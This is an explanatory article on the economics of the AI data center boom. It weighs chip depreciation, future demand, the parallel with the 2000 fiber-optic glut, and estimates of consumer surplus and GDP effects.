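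Even on the six-year assumption, revenue that only matched depreciation would fall well short of making a profit. Equipment depreciation would be about half of the one-gigawatt campus's yearly cost, with the rest going to buildings, electricity and the return to investors. The labs also keep some of the revenue to pay their own staff. However, revenue was growing about 2.75-fold a year in June, and the gap will close if revenue keeps growing faster than depreciation. Depreciation will jump, though, as the chips that hyperscalers bought in 2026 come into use.

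### Whether customers will use the new capacity

For now, AI computing is scarce. Early in 2026, Microsoft could not fill $80 billion of cloud orders because it lacked power, according to Futurum. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* (2026) explains that hyperscalers rent from much smaller neoclouds because building a large data center from scratch takes two to four years. Anthropic's expensive short-notice rentals in the third quarter also point to a shortage.

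But a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence about demand in 2028, when much of the capacity now on order will open. Air Street Press counted 100,128 of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips in operation on 1 July, another 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million only announced, so less than 5% of the total was running. If most of the rest arrives at about the same time, the shortage could become a glut within a year or two. Customers who expect a shortage also tend to order early and order extra, which makes demand look larger than it is.

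### The comparison with the fiber glut of 2000

Skeptics often compare AI data centers with the fiber-optic cables that telecom companies laid in the late 1990s. The companies expected internet traffic to grow enormously, and some investors believed it was doubling every 100 days when it was doubling about every year. Most of the new fiber stayed unused for years. Prices collapsed, and large carriers such as Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Traffic eventually grew as the optimists had expected, as *The Capex Cycle* (2026) points out, but too late to help the people who had paid for the cables.

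The AI boom resembles the telecom boom in many ways. Investors are again paying in advance for demand they expect to grow very fast. Equipment makers lent telecom companies money to buy their products, much as Nvidia now finances some of its customers. Technical progress also contributed to the telecom glut. New equipment let one strand of fiber carry many times more data, so capacity grew even where nobody laid new cable. Better models and software could do the same for AI by getting more useful work out of each chip. If demand for AI tasks grew tenfold and each task needed a tenth of the computing, existing chips could handle all of it.

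The clearest difference is that AI companies sell much of their capacity before they switch it on, whereas telecom companies laid much of their fiber without a customer in mind. Benaich reports that CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts of operating capacity at the end of June and 4.2 gigawatts of contracted power by 11 August. Contracted power is the power CoreWeave has secured, not what customers have ordered, but hyperscalers also have backlogs of hundreds of billions of dollars.

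Signed contracts still don't prove that final customers want the capacity. In 2000 and 2001, telecom companies sold one another the right to use their networks, sometimes in swaps, and recorded the deals as revenue. They could do this without any household or business sending data. AI contracts are more substantial because the labs use the computing, but most are also promises between companies in the same supply chain. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, about 65 times the $13.8 billion that its own customers had committed to paying it at the end of September. The difference has to come from customers who can leave at any time, or from new investors.

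The AI buildout also differs from the telecom buildout in how it is funded, but this difference is shrinking. *The Capex Cycle*, an investor's research note from June, describes the AI buildout as mostly paid for from operating cash flow, whereas telecom companies relied heavily on debt. In July, 冯 reported that Alphabet's free cash flow, the operating cash left after capex, had turned negative despite strong revenue growth.

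AI equipment also ages much faster than fiber. A cable that nobody used in 2001 could still carry video ten years later, and the companies that bought fiber cheaply after the crash did well. On the example campus, the equipment would have no book value after five years. The buildings and power systems would keep $10.3 billion of their value, a quarter of the original $41 billion. A company that bought the campus after a crash would get a valuable grid connection, but the chips would be old.

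Because AI chips age quickly, a glut would cost investors more but would probably be shorter. If companies stopped buying chips, they would still retire roughly a fifth of their equipment each year, and even modest growth in demand would soon use up the surplus. Fiber, by contrast, stayed in the ground and kept prices low for years. The comparison with fiber is a good reason to doubt that rapid growth guarantees a return, but the AI industry seems less likely to end up with years of unused capacity. If the investment fails, the more likely reason is that customers use the chips but pay too little to cover their cost.

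### Returns to investors and benefits to society

An investment can lose money for its owners and still benefit other people. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites research that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from fast internet access. Many investors who paid for the early internet never shared in those gains.

Something similar is already happening with AI. Stanford researchers estimate that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the US reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier, according to Virtual Uncle, a blog that summarized their findings. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. A person who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot but uses it for free gains $30 a month in surplus, none of which goes to the company that runs it. Data center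 owners can't use this surplus to repay their loans. Competition that lowers the price of AI increases the surplus but reduces investors' returns.

A panel of experts at Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which reports every five years, was more pessimistic, concluding on 10 November 2026 that "AI is not yet paying its way." *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel found investment in data centers and chips had surpassed earlier booms and was straining supplies of energy and fresh water. The panel saw no effect of AI in macroeconomic data, which would show a benefit to the whole economy, or in companies' returns, which would show a benefit to investors.

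That verdict may change, because macroeconomic data are slow to show the effects of a technology that most firms barely use. The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Carollo and colleagues also find only small effects on productivity so far, and they attribute productivity's recent improvement to causes that predate generative AI.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, separates the economic effects of the spending from those of AI itself. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, Furman estimates that building data centers has raised GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment, and imports don't add to US output. The rise in AI shares has also made people richer and more willing to spend. Together, data center construction and the gains in AI shares have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered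 unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

These estimates measure demand, which would rise the same way even if the data centers proved useless. They leave out any productivity gain, and Furman describes the signs of one as "debatable and not large". Because the economy was already close to full employment, part of the extra demand raises interest rates, which reduces other investment, such as housing. The estimates come from a single model, as Furman says, but they are a useful correction to claims that the construction boom is sustaining the US economy.

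Productivity could matter far more in the long run. In the July interview, Furman estimated that AI may have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity growth since 2019, and he expected annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put $670 billion at about 2% of US GDP, so one extra point of growth would be worth around $335 billion in its first year and more each year after that. That exceeds the $230 billion a year that customers might have to pay to support the hyperscalers' 2026 investment. But most of the gain would go to workers, other companies and their customers, and AI companies could collect only the part they managed to charge for.

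Other economists doubt that the gain will come so soon. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD said that productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from an "AI miracle", and that it slowed in 2026. Any benefits may also be uneven. Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024, although AI may not be the only cause.

A failed investment would also hurt people who own no AI shares. Furman's model is roughly symmetric, so if companies stopped building and the stock gains disappeared, the economy would lose about as much output as it has gained, and lose it faster.
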